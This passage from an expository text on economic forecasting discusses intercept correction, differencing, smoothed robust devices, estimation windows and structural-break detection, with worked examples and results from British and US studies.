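In *Sample Period Simulations and Mechanical Ex Post Forecasts*, a later chapter of the same book, Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974) tested the two automatic rules on both models. They used the actual values of outside variables such as government spending, so errors in predicting these could not affect the results. They forecast up to four quarters ahead with no adjustment, the constant Wharton rule and the fading rule, both within the estimation period and after it.

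Both rules improved the Office of Business Economics model's forecasts one quarter ahead after the estimation period. Over all horizons, the adjustments greatly reduced the part of the squared error that came from bias, but increased the part that came from forecasts and outcomes not moving together. Both effects were larger under the constant rule, whose forecasts of real output were worse than the unadjusted ones after the first quarter. Haitovsky and colleagues saw no theoretical reason to make the adjustment the same size at every horizon. The later theory justifies doing so, but only for a lasting shift. Without a shift, a constant correction accumulates noise with each step, which fits what they found.

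### Wages and prices in Britain after 1979

Clements and Hendry tested their theory on a British example in which a long-run relation appeared to have changed. Their model had three variables: hourly earnings, retail prices and the unemployment rate, all in logarithms, so an error of 0.01 is about 1%. It was an equilibrium-correction model, with a long-run relation in the equations for earnings and prices. They estimated it on data from 1966 to the end of 1979. Margaret Thatcher's government took office in 1979 and a deep recession followed, and both may have altered the relation.

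They estimated the model only once, then made forecasts for 1 to 12 quarters ahead from the end of 1979 and from each later quarter until the data ran out in early 1993. This gave 53 forecasts one quarter ahead and 42 forecasts twelve quarters ahead. They compared the model with one in differences, which forecasts changes in the variables and contains no long-run relation.

By the 1990s the gap between earnings and the level implied by the old long-run relation was more than 10% lower than at the start of the data. The model treated this as a temporary departure, so its forecasts of earnings growth were too high by an average of 0.8 percentage points a quarter, when actual growth averaged about 2% a quarter. When Clements and Hendry dropped the long-run terms from the equations, the bias halved. A version with a long-run relation estimated on the full data up to 1993 also forecast well, but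 a forecaster in 1979 would not have had those data.

Clements and Hendry tried both the latest residual and the average of the latest four. For earnings, with errors measured as outcome minus forecast, they found:

| Forecasts of earnings | 4 quarters: bias | 4 quarters: standard deviation | 12 quarters: bias | 12 quarters: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | −0.036 | 0.038 | −0.089 | 0.037 |
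| Constant correction, last residual | −0.009 | 0.044 | −0.032 | 0.122 |
| Constant correction, average of four | −0.013 | 0.029 | −0.041 | 0.080 |
| First-step correction, last residual | −0.030 | 0.033 | −0.087 | 0.038 |
| Model in differences | −0.019 | 0.026 | −0.070 | 0.028 |

At 12 quarters the uncorrected forecasts of earnings were about 9% too high on average. The constant correction based on the last residual removed almost two thirds of this bias but more than tripled the standard deviation. As a result, the root mean squared error, which combines the two, rose from 0.096 to 0.126. Basing the correction on the average of four residuals reduced it to 0.090, and the model in differences gave 0.075. The average of four helped more at four quarters, where it cut the root mean squared error from 0.052 to 0.032, about the same as the model in differences.

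For prices at 12 quarters, even the average of four made the forecasts worse. It reduced the bias from −0.055 to 0.001 but raised the standard deviation from 0.050 to 0.106, so the added noise outweighed the reduction in bias.

As the formulas predict, the first-step correction helped at short horizons and had almost no effect on bias or variance at 12 quarters.

The constant correction did not remove all of the bias in earnings. It would have done so after a single shift, but the gap from the old relation kept widening through the 1980s, so each residual was probably out of date by the time the forecaster used it.

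Clements and Hendry's overall score, the sum of the squared errors for the three variables, is more favourable to correction. With corrections to all the equations and an average of four residuals, the corrected model beat the model in differences at horizons up to ten quarters, by about 20% at short horizons. However, unemployment swings far more than earnings or prices, and at 12 quarters it accounts for about 95% of the uncorrected model's total. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of the earnings and price forecasts. The forecasts also overlap heavily, and the 12-quarter ones cover only about four separate three-year periods, all in one country and after one change of regime.

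Clements and Hendry could not use the constant correction for unemployment because it greatly increased the squared errors. Their unemployment equation forecast changes and had nothing to pull the level back. In the running series, a constant correction adds at most twice the residual in total, however far ahead the forecast reaches, since A never exceeds 2. In an equation for changes alone, every step adds the whole residual again, so the forecast of the level twelve periods ahead contains the latest shock twelve times. If the shocks have a variance of 1 and the growth rate is otherwise constant, the correction raises the error variance from 12 to 156. Clements and Hendry let the correction to the unemployment equation tail off instead. The break-even rule still holds in such an equation, but a correction that fails it does far more damage because the noise grows with the horizon.

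### What forecasters' judgement added

Those tests used automatic rules. Published forecasts combine rules with judgement, and studies of British modelling teams tried to measure how much each contributed. This was possible because a research bureau at the University of Warwick archived each team's forecast together with its assumptions and adjustments.

Wallis and Whitley (1991), in *Sources of error in forecasts and expectations*, used this archive to study four teams' forecasts from 1984 to 1988. Fildes and Stekler (1999) describe the method in *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*. A researcher first runs the model with the actual values of the outside variables and no adjustments, which gives the model's own error. Running it again with the forecaster's adjustments shows how much they helped or hurt. The difference between this second run and the published forecast comes from the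 forecaster's guesses about the outside variables.

Wallis and Whitley found that the adjustments substantially improved accuracy. A good part of the improvement came from adjustments that put the model on track at the start of the forecast period, as an automatic intercept correction does. The published forecasts usually beat the unadjusted model even when the model had the actual values of the outside variables.

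Turner (1990), in *The role of judgement in macroeconomic forecasting*, compared a forecast by NIESR with one by the London Business School. Only a few adjustments had a major effect, but these explained part of the difference between the two forecasts. Turner therefore urged forecasters to publish an account of their adjustments, which could be short because so few had a major effect.

Judgement is hard to separate from correction in these studies because, as Fildes and Stekler point out, forecasters also adjust their results through the outside variables. When researchers replaced the forecasters' guesses for these variables with the actual values, accuracy often got worse, which suggests that the forecasters had chosen their guesses partly to offset faults in the model. Different teams' forecasts were also closer together after adjustment. This may mean that several teams had recognised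 the same problem, or that they were watching each other.

The best evidence on judgement alone comes from the United States. In 1990 McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, obtained both the published and the mechanical forecasts of four prominent forecasters. The mechanical forecasts already corrected for recent residuals by a fixed rule, so the comparison shows what judgement added to that correction. Judgement made 62% of the 841 forecasts one quarter ahead more accurate. The share was 90% for short-term interest rates, for which forecasters already had recent data that a quarterly model could not use. It was only 36% for imports, for which they had little reliable recent data.

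The benefit shrank at longer horizons. One quarter ahead, judgement lowered the typical error for 18 of 21 variables, but eight quarters ahead it did so for only 11, about as many as expected by chance. The record covers only three years, so the results at longer horizons rest on few separate outcomes.

McNees also measured whether the adjustments were the right size. Of the adjustments to forecasts one quarter ahead, 26% were in the wrong direction. Another 28% were in the right direction but too large, including some (11% of all adjustments) so large that the forecast would have been better without them. The remaining 46% were too small. He also calculated the weight that each forecaster should have put on the adjustments. In 32 cases the weight was clearly below 1, and in 13 it was clearly above 1. This is what we would expect from the formula for partial correction, because the surprise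 that prompts an adjustment is partly noise, and a forecaster who acts on all of it will adjust too much.

Judgement can also lead forecasters to reject a correction that the data support. The OBR's forecasters expected the productivity shortfall to fade, whereas a constant correction would have carried it forward but added some noise. Fildes and Stekler nevertheless conclude that judgement improves model forecasts. They call the evidence unequivocal in their abstract but only weakly favourable when they discuss the studies by McNees and others. The weaker description fits McNees's figures better.

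Adjustments also affect how much a forecast changes from one round to the next. Clements (1995), in *Rationality and the Role of Judgement in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, found that forecasters' intercept corrections seemed to make successive forecasts vary less than the model's own. Automatic corrections based on one residual tend to make them vary more, since a new shock enters the correction every period. Presumably the forecasters smoothed out some of that noise by hand.

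### The objection that correction is a fudge

Critics of large economic models argued that if a model needed so much adjustment, its equations could not be a sound account of the economy. McNees reports that they took the practice as direct evidence that the models were "incredible", the economist Christopher Sims's word. Kling (2011), in *Macroeconometrics*, an attack on such modeling as a whole, argues that add factors make models more accurate but compromise their integrity. A forecaster who can always add a number to remove the last error may never have to find out why the model was wrong.

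The critics also had reason to doubt the motives for these adjustments. According to Backhouse and Cherrier's *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modeling*, a history of a large American model of the 1960s and 1970s, once modelling became a private business, clients paid for the adjustments that critics called fudging. A client with money at stake in next quarter's figure would want the best number, whether or not it came from the equations.

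Clements and Hendry reply in the 1998 chapter that the model is not the mechanism that produces the data, and that the mechanism changes. Hendry concedes that corrections have no justification when a model is correctly specified, and in a world that never changed they would only add variance. But even an exactly right equation fails once the mean moves, so needing a correction after a shift doesn't show that the model was bad before it. Adding a number to a linear equation also leaves its slopes unchanged, so the model's predictions of a policy's effects stay the same, whether they were right or wrong.

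This is a good defence of correcting after a shift, but it doesn't cover every adjustment forecasters make. Wallis and Whitley read the poor performance of the unadjusted models as a sign that the models were partly misspecified, so the critics were right about at least some of them. When a model is misspecified, the correction improves the forecast but leaves the fault in the equations. A correction that forecasters have needed for years, with no event to explain it, probably points to such a fault, which modellers should repair.

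Forecasters can make this visible by publishing the uncorrected forecast and the size of the correction alongside the final forecast. McNees wanted forecasters and users to know both forecasts, for much the same reason that Turner wanted the adjustments explained. If forecasters had published both, readers could have seen the over-adjustment that McNees found only because four forecasters agreed to give him their unpublished numbers.

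## Differencing and smoothed robust devices

Intercept correction leaves the outdated constant in the equation and adds a number to offset it. A forecaster can instead remove the constant by differencing the model, which means subtracting last period's equation from this period's and forecasting from the result. Economists had long differenced their data before fitting a model, but Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, proposed fitting the model in its usual form and differencing it only to forecast. This removes the constants that may have shifted and keeps the estimated responses of one variable to another.

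### Subtracting last period's equation

For the running series, the two versions of the equation are:

this period: y(t) = 5 + 0.5 × y(t−1) + e(t)

last period: y(t−1) = 5 + 0.5 × y(t−2) + e(t−1)

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

y(t) − y(t−1) = 0.5 × (y(t−1) − y(t−2)) + e(t) − e(t−1)

Differencing removes the 5 and keeps the slope of 0.5. If T is the forecast origin and the forecaster sets the shocks to zero, the forecast for the next period is y(T) + 0.5 × (y(T) − y(T−1)).

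Intercept correction gives the same forecast. The model's own forecast is 5 + 0.5 × y(T), and the latest residual is y(T) − 5 − 0.5 × y(T−1). Adding them cancels the 5s and leaves y(T) + 0.5 × (y(T) − y(T−1)).

After the shift, the differenced model gives the same forecasts as a constant correction at every horizon, with the same error variance.

Castle and colleagues show in their 2016 overview that the equivalence holds for whole systems of equations. Hendry more cautiously describes the differenced model as only acting like an intercept correction, because its error term is different. But the two forecasts are the same whenever the forecaster adds the latest residual from the same estimated equation.

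### Latest values in place of old constants

For an equilibrium-correction model, the ordinary and differenced forecasts of growth are:

ordinary: γ + α × (gap(T) − μ)

differenced: growth(T) + α × (gap(T) − gap(T−1))

The differenced forecast replaces γ, the old average growth rate, with the latest growth rate, and μ, the old mean gap, with the previous gap. Hendry, who credits an anonymous referee with the idea, treats these two observations as fast-adapting estimates of the constants. Each is noisy because it rests on a single period, but it is up to date.

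Each of the two estimates can be far off. In the running series, γ is 0, α is −0.5 and the mean has moved to 14. When y rises from 10 to 12, the device uses the latest change of 2 in place of the average growth rate of 0, and the previous value of 10 in place of the mean of 14. The forecast change is still correct, at 2 − 0.5 × (12 − 10) = 1, because the forecast depends on γ and μ only through the equation's intercept, γ − α × μ. The latest change minus α times the previous value equals the new intercept plus one shock, so the errors in the two estimates cancel except for that shock.

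This works only if the forecaster replaces both constants. Hendry also tried keeping the old growth rate and replacing only the mean. In the running series, that forecast misses by 2 one period after the shift, then by 1, then by 0.5, because the old growth rate of 0 omits the series' climb to the new mean.

### A rule with no model in it

The double-differenced device is even simpler. It forecasts that the next change will equal the latest one, so its forecast for the running series is 2 × y(T) − y(T−1). Most economic series do not speed up forever, so changes in their growth rates average about zero and the rule is right on average.

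Hendry argues that such a crude rule succeeds because the latest growth rate comes from the current economy. It already reflects every cause at work, including those the forecaster doesn't know about, and every recent change in their effects. But it is one period old and includes last period's shock.

The rule can beat a model even when nothing has shifted. In one of Hendry's examples, the model omits a variable that is as noisy as the ordinary shocks and keeps more than three quarters of its deviation from one period to the next. The latest growth rate captures much of that variable's effect, and this benefit outweighs the extra shock. After a shift, however, he expects the differenced model to have lower bias and variance than the double-differenced device, because it also uses the gap's effect on growth. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that several of these transformations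 turn the model into a naive rule that is often hard to beat.

A model can also end up close to such a rule by accident. *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2024) fits a simple autoregression to monthly UK output in 2019 and 2020, which included the first lockdowns. The model fitted those two years badly, but its one-month-ahead forecasts for 2021 and early 2022 were far more accurate than that fit. The collapse in output had pushed the estimated slope towards 1, and with a slope of 1 the forecast starts from the latest value and no longer returns to a long-run mean.

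### Averaging the last few values

A forecaster can reduce the noise by averaging. The smoothed devices replace γ with the average of the last r growth rates, and μ with the average of the m gaps before the latest one:

forecast growth = average of last r growth rates + α × (gap(T) − average of the m previous gaps)

The device is the differenced model when r and m are both 1, and nearly the original model when both are as long as the whole record. When r and m are equal, it gives the same forecast as an intercept correction based on the average of the last r residuals, by the same algebra as before.

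These are the mean squared errors of forecasts one period ahead in the running series, before and after the mean moves from 10 to 14:

| Forecast | No shift | Period of the shift | 1 period later | 2 periods later | 3 periods later | Long after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Differenced model | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Smoothed, r = m = 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
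| Smoothed, r = m = 4 | 1.25 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Double-differenced device | 3.33 | 7.33 | 4.33 | 3.58 | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Latest value carried forward | 1.33 | 5.33 | 2.33 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.33 |

As with averaged residuals, smoothing adds less forecast error in stable periods but adapts more slowly. The last row is the simplest rule, a random walk forecast, which predicts no change. It does well here because the series in the running example doesn't grow and soon settles at its new mean.

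Smoothing also reduces the effect of a measurement error. When the latest figure is 2 too high, an intercept-corrected or differenced forecast is 3 too high, and a double-differenced forecast is 4 too high. Smoothing over four periods reduces the error to 1.5. *Robust approaches to forecasting* (2015) works out the bias and variance of the smoothed devices after measurement errors and location shifts. According to Castle and colleagues' overview, the devices reduce the root mean squared error when the shift is large relative to the model's ordinary shocks.

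### Smoothing several steps ahead

Smoothing matters more at longer horizons because any error in the estimated growth rate enters the forecast once for every period. Suppose a series grows at a constant rate plus independent shocks of variance 1, and the forecaster projects the average growth of the last n periods over the next h periods. The variance of the error in the forecast level is then:

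h + h²/n

Twenty quarters ahead, the variance is 420 if the forecaster uses only the latest growth rate and 70 if the forecaster averages the last eight. It would be 20 if the forecaster knew the true rate.

Averaging growth over several quarters helps with shifts in growth, which are often small next to quarterly noise. Hendry gives 1.5% as a representative standard deviation for a model's quarterly errors. Doubling annual growth from 2.5% to 5% adds only about 0.6 percentage points a quarter, or 0.4 standard deviations. A forecaster who ignored such a shift would have a mean squared error of 84 twenty quarters ahead, in units of the quarterly variance. Using only the latest quarter's growth rate would raise this to 420, while averaging the last eight quarters would lower it to 70. The full gain requires all eight quarters to come after the shift.

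In 2022, Martinez, Castle and Hendry developed smoothed devices for several horizons. Their method for UK productivity is a smooth random walk, which estimates its average from the previous two years of data. In their 2026 submission, Castle and colleagues compared it with the OBR's forecasts. On data up to early 2020, the smooth random walk was substantially more accurate from about five quarters ahead. On data up to 2025, the two were about equally accurate up to around ten quarters ahead, and beyond that the smooth random walk's advantage grew with the horizon.

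The lockdowns probably explain the smaller advantage at middle horizons. Measured productivity was volatile in 2020, and a two-year average would have carried those temporary movements into later forecasts. Unlike the 2022 paper, the comparison also used the figures available to forecasters at each date, including early estimates of hours worked. The pattern is similar for the definition of productivity that the OBR adopted in 2022, but only about three years of outcomes exist, too few to test a five-year forecast. Martinez, Castle and Hendry also reported that smoothing greatly reduced persistent errors in forecasts of US Treasury yields.

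The break-even rule for intercept correction did not depend on the horizon, but it assumed a known slope and residuals that all came from after the shift. The choice is more complicated when those conditions fail. *postshock* (2026), which presents software for forecasting after shocks, cites later work by Chevillon in which the best strategy for forecasting several steps ahead depends on the horizon, the sample size and the timing of the shift.

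### Money in Britain after 1984

Hendry tested differencing on a forecast failure with a known cause. Economists had modelled British holdings of narrow money, roughly cash and chequing accounts, as depending on prices, spending and the interest people gave up by holding money. The Banking Act of 1984 legalised interest on chequing accounts, which sharply reduced the cost of holding money, but the old model still measured that cost by the full market interest rate. It forecast a large fall in money holdings during the largest sustained rise on record.

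For 20 one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 1984 to 1989, the old model's root mean squared error was 4.9%. Differencing the model reduced this to 1.8% and reduced the average error from 4.4% to 0.4%. The root mean squared error was 2.25% for the double-differenced device and 1.8% for a simple average of the last four growth rates.

Hendry then ran the test on a model that subtracted the new interest payments from the cost of holding money, so that no shift remained. Differencing raised this model's root mean squared error from 1.14% to 1.79%. That 0.65-point increase is smaller than the 3.1-point reduction from differencing when there was a shift.

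The money equations used the interest rate and inflation of the same quarter, which a real forecaster would not yet have. When Hendry forecast those variables too, the better model's error rose to 1.59%, and the model lost much of its advantage over differencing. A forecaster in 1984 could have learned about the Act from a newspaper, but would still have needed an estimate of how strongly people would respond to it.

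### Output growth in the Great Recession

The two tests in Castle and colleagues' 2016 overview compare a period with a clear shift to one without. For output, Castle and colleagues compare the autoregression described earlier, whose data began in 1958, with a vector autoregression, in which output growth, inflation and the Bank of England's interest rate each depend on past values of all three. The vector autoregression's forecasts covered 13 of the 14 quarters from 2008 to 2011, because the inflation data ended one quarter earlier.

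For unemployment, they estimated models on annual data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast the rate one year ahead for 2009 to 2014. The vector autoregression here combined unemployment with the long-term real interest rate minus the growth rate of output. Both sets of results are in percentage points:

| Forecast | Output growth: bias | Output growth: root mean squared error | Unemployment: bias | Unemployment: root mean squared error |
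|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | −1.13 | 1.646 | | |
| Autoregression, last residual added | −0.10 | 0.980 | | |
| Vector autoregression | −1.21 | 2.035 | 0.20 | 0.901 |
| Vector autoregression, differenced | −0.02 | 1.144 | −0.24 | 1.101 |
| Equilibrium-correction model | | | 0.14 | 1.078 |
| Equilibrium-correction model, differenced | | | −0.33 | 1.366 |
| Latest value carried forward | −0.11 | 1.614 | 0.08 | 0.995 |
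| Double-differenced device | −0.03 | 1.159 | −0.30 | 1.053 |
| Smoothed, r = m = 2 | −0.06 | 1.347 | −0.26 | 1.013 |
| Smoothed, r = m = 4 | −0.09 | 1.802 | −0.28 | 1.031 |

Adding the last residual cut the autoregression's root mean squared error for output growth by about 40%. The break-even rule implied a slight increase, but it assumes that errors vary independently around the bias. With independent errors, the correction would have raised their standard deviation from 1.20 to about 1.70. Instead it fell to about 0.97, which implies a correlation of roughly two thirds between one quarter's error and the next. The recession brought several bad quarters in a row, so the last error was a good predictor of the next one even apart from the bias.

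The vector autoregression was among the worst forecasters of output growth, but its differenced version, which used the same estimated coefficients, was among the best. Castle and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that the fitted models remain useful, because corrected and differenced models tended to beat rules that don't use a fitted model. The margin was small in some cases, such as that of the double-differenced device, which came very close to the differenced vector autoregression.

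Smoothing over four quarters gave a bias of only −0.09 but a higher root mean squared error than the uncorrected autoregression. Growth fell and recovered within a few quarters, so a four-quarter average was too high on the way down and too low on the way up, and these errors cancelled in the bias. A near-zero bias is therefore weak evidence that a device has adapted well.

Castle and colleagues used one version of the data, published in July 2011, for all the forecasts. Forecasters at the time had earlier estimates that statisticians later revised. A device that depends on the latest one or two figures would probably have done worse with those earlier estimates.

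### Unemployment, where nothing had shifted

Output fell by 6% in 2008–09, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. After a 2% fall in output in 1991–92, unemployment had risen from 7% to 10%. Castle and colleagues suggest that low interest rates offset the fall in growth within the model's explanatory variable, so the mean of unemployment given that variable hardly moved.

The corrections therefore had little bias to remove, and they added noise. Differencing raised the vector autoregression's root mean squared error from 0.901 to 1.101, which is about a 50% increase in mean squared error, and it made the equilibrium-correction model less accurate too. One-step forecasts from the differenced and intercept-corrected versions are identical, so each row for a differenced model also applies to the intercept-corrected one. Smoothing raised the error less, with values of 1.013 and 1.031.

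Six annual forecasts can't establish much, so Castle and colleagues repeated the exercise for 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift. Robust devices forecast best in both periods, though the best ones differed. In the 1940s they were the latest value and the double-differenced device. In the late 1970s the double-differenced device did well again, as did an intercept-corrected vector autoregression. Castle and colleagues regard predicting which device will do well as an unsolved problem.

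### The price of insurance

Castle and colleagues describe all robust devices, like intercept correction, as insurance. Whether a device is worth using depends on how often shifts occur, how large they are and how long modellers take to repair the equations.

Suppose the intercept of the running series shifts by 2 once every 50 periods, and the modellers need ten periods to find its new value. Averaged over the 50 periods, the uncorrected model's mean squared error is 1.8 and the differenced model's is 2.08, so differencing makes the forecasts worse. Smoothing over four periods lowers the average to 1.4. If the modellers need 20 periods, the uncorrected model's average rises to 2.6 and both devices beat it, since neither uses the old intercept. The OBR's productivity forecasts were too high for more than a decade, and when a bias lasts that long, even differencing is worthwhile despite the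 error it adds.

Hendry thinks differencing is probably less worthwhile for more frequent data, because a shift that happens about once in ten years comes once in 10 annual forecasts but only once in 120 monthly ones.

Like intercept correction, the other robust devices can't reduce the error in the period when the shift happens. In that period, every device in the first table had a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected model, because it missed the shift by as much and added noise. The same is true of a five-year forecast if the shift comes in the second year. Hendry stresses that all these methods are equally biased when a break comes after the forecaster has published.

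## Re-estimating, modelling the break and averaging forecasts

Intercept correction and differencing adjust the forecast but keep the model's original slopes. A forecaster can also refit the model to recent data, search for the date of the break or add a term for the break. Any of these could repair the equations as well as the forecasts, but they need data from after the break, which are scarcest just after it, when the forecasts are worst. A forecaster who can't yet tell which repair is right can average the forecasts of several models, or weight a correction by the probability that a break has occurred.

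### How much old data to keep

Suppose the intercept of the running series has shifted, and the forecaster re-estimates it from a window of recent data, treating the slope of 0.5 as known. With a window of four periods, this gives the same forecast as adding the average of the last four residuals. If the window contains only data from after the shift, the estimate has no bias but a high variance. Including data from before the shift lowers the variance but biases the estimate towards the old intercept.

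Let d be the shift in the intercept, σ² the variance of the shocks, n the number of periods since the shift and m the number of older periods in the window. One period ahead:

bias = d × m / (m + n)

error variance = σ² + σ² / (m + n)

As an illustration with made-up numbers, take a forecast made five periods after the shift, with 50 earlier periods on record and shocks of variance 1. The mean squared errors are:

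| Window | No shift | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 periods | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Last 8 periods | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.69 |
| All 55 periods | 1.02 | 1.22 | 4.32 |

Using three periods of old data reduces the error after a shift of 0.5, because the fall in variance outweighs the squared bias, but any old data make the forecast worse after a shift of 2. In this simple case, keeping all the old data beats dropping them all if the shift is smaller than σ × √(1/n + 1/m), or 0.47. Twenty periods after the shift, the threshold falls to 0.26. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that the same trade-off arises in regressions with several inputs. When the slope may have changed too, the best window also depends on whether the series became more or less persistent, according to *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts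 from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*.

Choosing the best window requires knowing when the shift happened and how large it was. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, compared several rules that don't require this. A rolling window always uses the same number of recent periods. Discounting uses all the data but gives observations gradually less weight the older they are. A third rule makes a forecast from every possible window that ends today and averages the forecasts.

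They simulated 150-period series whose intercept shifted in period 110, and forecast one period ahead from period 100 onwards. The figures below are root mean squared errors relative to a model fitted to all the data, so a figure below 1 is an improvement:

| Method | No shift | Intercept rises by 0.8 | Intercept rises by 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window of 20 periods | 1.09 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
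| Rolling window of 60 periods | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Discounting by 5% a period | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Discounting, average of 10%, 20% and 30% | 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Monitoring, then re-estimation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Short estimation windows and heavy discounting of older data improve forecasts most after a large shift, but they also reduce accuracy most when there is no shift. Averaging forecasts over all windows loses almost no accuracy in a stable period, and the forecaster doesn't have to choose a window length.

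Eklund and colleagues then forecast 94 British and 97 American economic series. Averaging over windows cut the typical error for the British series by 8% in 1992–1999 and by 10% in 2000–2008. For the American series, it raised the error by 3% in 1975–1986 and cut it by 5% in 1998–2008. In the earlier American period, none of the methods beat the model fitted to all the data. A standard test found breaks in 33 of the British series but only six of the American ones, which probably explains much of the difference. The forecasts used revised data rather than the figures available at the time.

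### What refitting does to the slopes

Refitting can damage a model with a causal structure. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, refitted the old British money equation as data arrived after the 1984 Act. Its feedback coefficient, which measures how fast money holdings return to their long-run relation, was −0.10 on the earlier data but −0.05 on the full data up to 1989. The old long-run relation was wrong, so least squares could reduce the errors only by weakening the pull towards it. The refitted equation tracked the data better but was losing the relation that gave it economic meaning. The estimated effect of interest rates within that relation also changed, although people's response to the cost of holding money had not.

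Refitting is much more useful when the model is still right and only its inputs have changed. If two inputs have always moved together, the data can't separate their effects, and the forecasts suffer once the inputs move apart. But the first observation after they separate is very informative. In a stylised example with 50 past observations, Castle and colleagues show that the separation adds about ten times the shock variance to the mean squared error. One period later the addition is still 9.8 times the shock variance with the old estimates, but about 0.9 times after refitting. (They give 0.5, but their formula yields 0.9.)

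### Finding the date of the break

A forecaster who knew the date of the break could refit the model with the right window or leave the old period out of the estimates. When the dates are unknown, the standard test is Bai and Perron's. It splits the record at every possible set of dates, refits the model to each segment and selects the dates that reduce the squared residuals most. Each segment needs enough data to fit the model, so such tests usually don't look for breaks in the last 5–15% of the record. With 25 years of quarterly data, the test can't find breaks in the last one to four years, which are the ones that matter most to a forecaster.

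The test also assumes that the forecaster runs it only once. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. Repeated tests on a growing record share data, so the rate is lower, but still above 5%.

Monitoring methods deal with both problems. The forecaster adds up the one-period forecast errors as they arrive and raises an alarm if the sum crosses a boundary, set to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a chosen level. In the version by Eklund and colleagues, the forecaster waits five periods after an alarm, refits the model to the new data and gives the refitted model more weight each period. This is slow, as the last row of the table shows. On the British series, monitoring cut the typical error by only 2–3%, but in its worst result the error was 5% above the full-data model's, compared with 30% for averaging over windows.

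A detected break may also be too small to matter. Boot and Pick (2020), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, devised a test of whether allowing for a break would improve the forecasts. Across many economic series, it found far fewer breaks worth modelling than the usual tests detect. Pick's summary of this work, *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), describes the minimum size of a break worth modelling as "very large". As with windows, ignoring a shift that is clearly visible in the data can give better forecasts than estimating it.

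Indicator saturation can find breaks anywhere in the record, including near its end. The forecaster adds an indicator variable for every date. An impulse indicator equals 1 in a single period and 0 in all others, so it can absorb an outlier. A step indicator equals 1 up to some date and 0 afterwards, so it can absorb a location shift. The model then has more variables than observations, so software tests them in blocks and keeps the significant ones. The significance level must be strict, because testing 100 useless indicators at the 1% level would leave about one in the model by chance. In the running example, the right step indicator would get a coefficient of −2 and the intercept would become 7. The indicator is 0 in the forecast period, so the forecasts use the new intercept.

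A forecaster can date a break correctly and still make the forecasts worse. When Castle and colleagues applied indicator saturation to the autoregression for monthly British output described earlier, the procedure kept seven indicators for 24 months of data. With them, the model fitted the lockdown years closely but forecast much worse than it did without them.

They suspected that the indicators had treated changes in the slope as changes in the intercept. In their simulations, step indicators worked well after an intercept shift but usually gave the worst one-period forecasts after a slope shift. They therefore multiplied each step indicator by the lagged variable, which allows the slope to change at the same date, and let the software choose between the two versions. This was generally reliable in the simulations, but results on real data varied:

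| Annual British forecasts from 2010, root mean squared error | Wage growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| No indicators | 1.89 | 0.67 |
| Step indicators | 3.36 | 0.65 |
| Choice of step or slope indicators | 2.59 | 0.40 |

The errors are in percentage points, and the forecasts used actual same-year values of some inputs. Allowing for a slope change cut the unemployment errors by about 40%. For wages, the model without indicators was better than either version with them, and a plain autoregression was better still, with an error of 1.68. The slope indicators did not fix the output forecasts either, but adding impulse indicators for two or three lockdown months did. Castle and colleagues chose those months from a separate analysis of the pandemic.

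### Foreseeing a break and forecasting through one

None of these methods helps before the break. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for foreseeing a break. The break must be predictable, relevant information must exist, and the forecaster must have it at the forecast origin. The model must use that information, there must be a practical way to select the right model, and the forecasts must be accurate enough to be useful.

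Castle and colleagues give the example of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. The undersea earthquake had physical causes, but nobody had the data to predict it. Once the wave had started, sensors like those already installed in the Pacific could have warned the countries in its path, but the Indian Ocean had none. Forecasts of a tsunami's arrival now meet all six conditions. Castle and colleagues say they have no clear example from economics. Some warning signs were available before the 2008 crisis, such as the growth of risky mortgage lending. But the decision to let Lehman Brothers fail may not have been predictable, and the size of the loans that banks kept off their balance sheets became known only later.

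A forecaster who misses the start of a break might still forecast the rest of it. Castle and colleagues simulated a series that suddenly began to depend on a second variable, which moved its intercept by four times the standard deviation of the shocks. One forecaster knew the form of the new equation and only had to estimate one new coefficient from the data after the break. Another added the last residual to each forecast. The second forecast more accurately for several periods, until the first had enough data to catch up. When the shift was only one standard deviation, the first forecaster's estimate of the coefficient was initially so unreliable that the forecasts were far worse than those made with no correction.

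They also considered a gradual location shift that moves fast at first and then levels off. A forecaster who knew the date and shape of the break, and had to estimate only its size and speed, had the same mean squared error one period ahead as one who used intercept correction or differencing. In simulations the three methods still performed similarly four periods later. In their 2008 study of British money they were slightly more favourable to modelling the break, and concluded that an estimated model of it "could outperform" the mechanical corrections. In that case economic theory suggested the shape of the break, since people would take time to learn about the new interest-bearing accounts.

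Breaks in a trend may be easier to model because the errors keep growing. In Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, the forecaster first treats a large error as a one-off and adds an impulse indicator. If the next error has the same sign and is larger, the forecaster adds a second indicator and tests whether a new trend can replace both. In simulations where the trend changed by at least twice the standard deviation of the shocks, the second indicator was significant in over 90% of runs. When there was no break, adding a new trend made the forecasts somewhat worse, especially when only one observation was available to estimate it.

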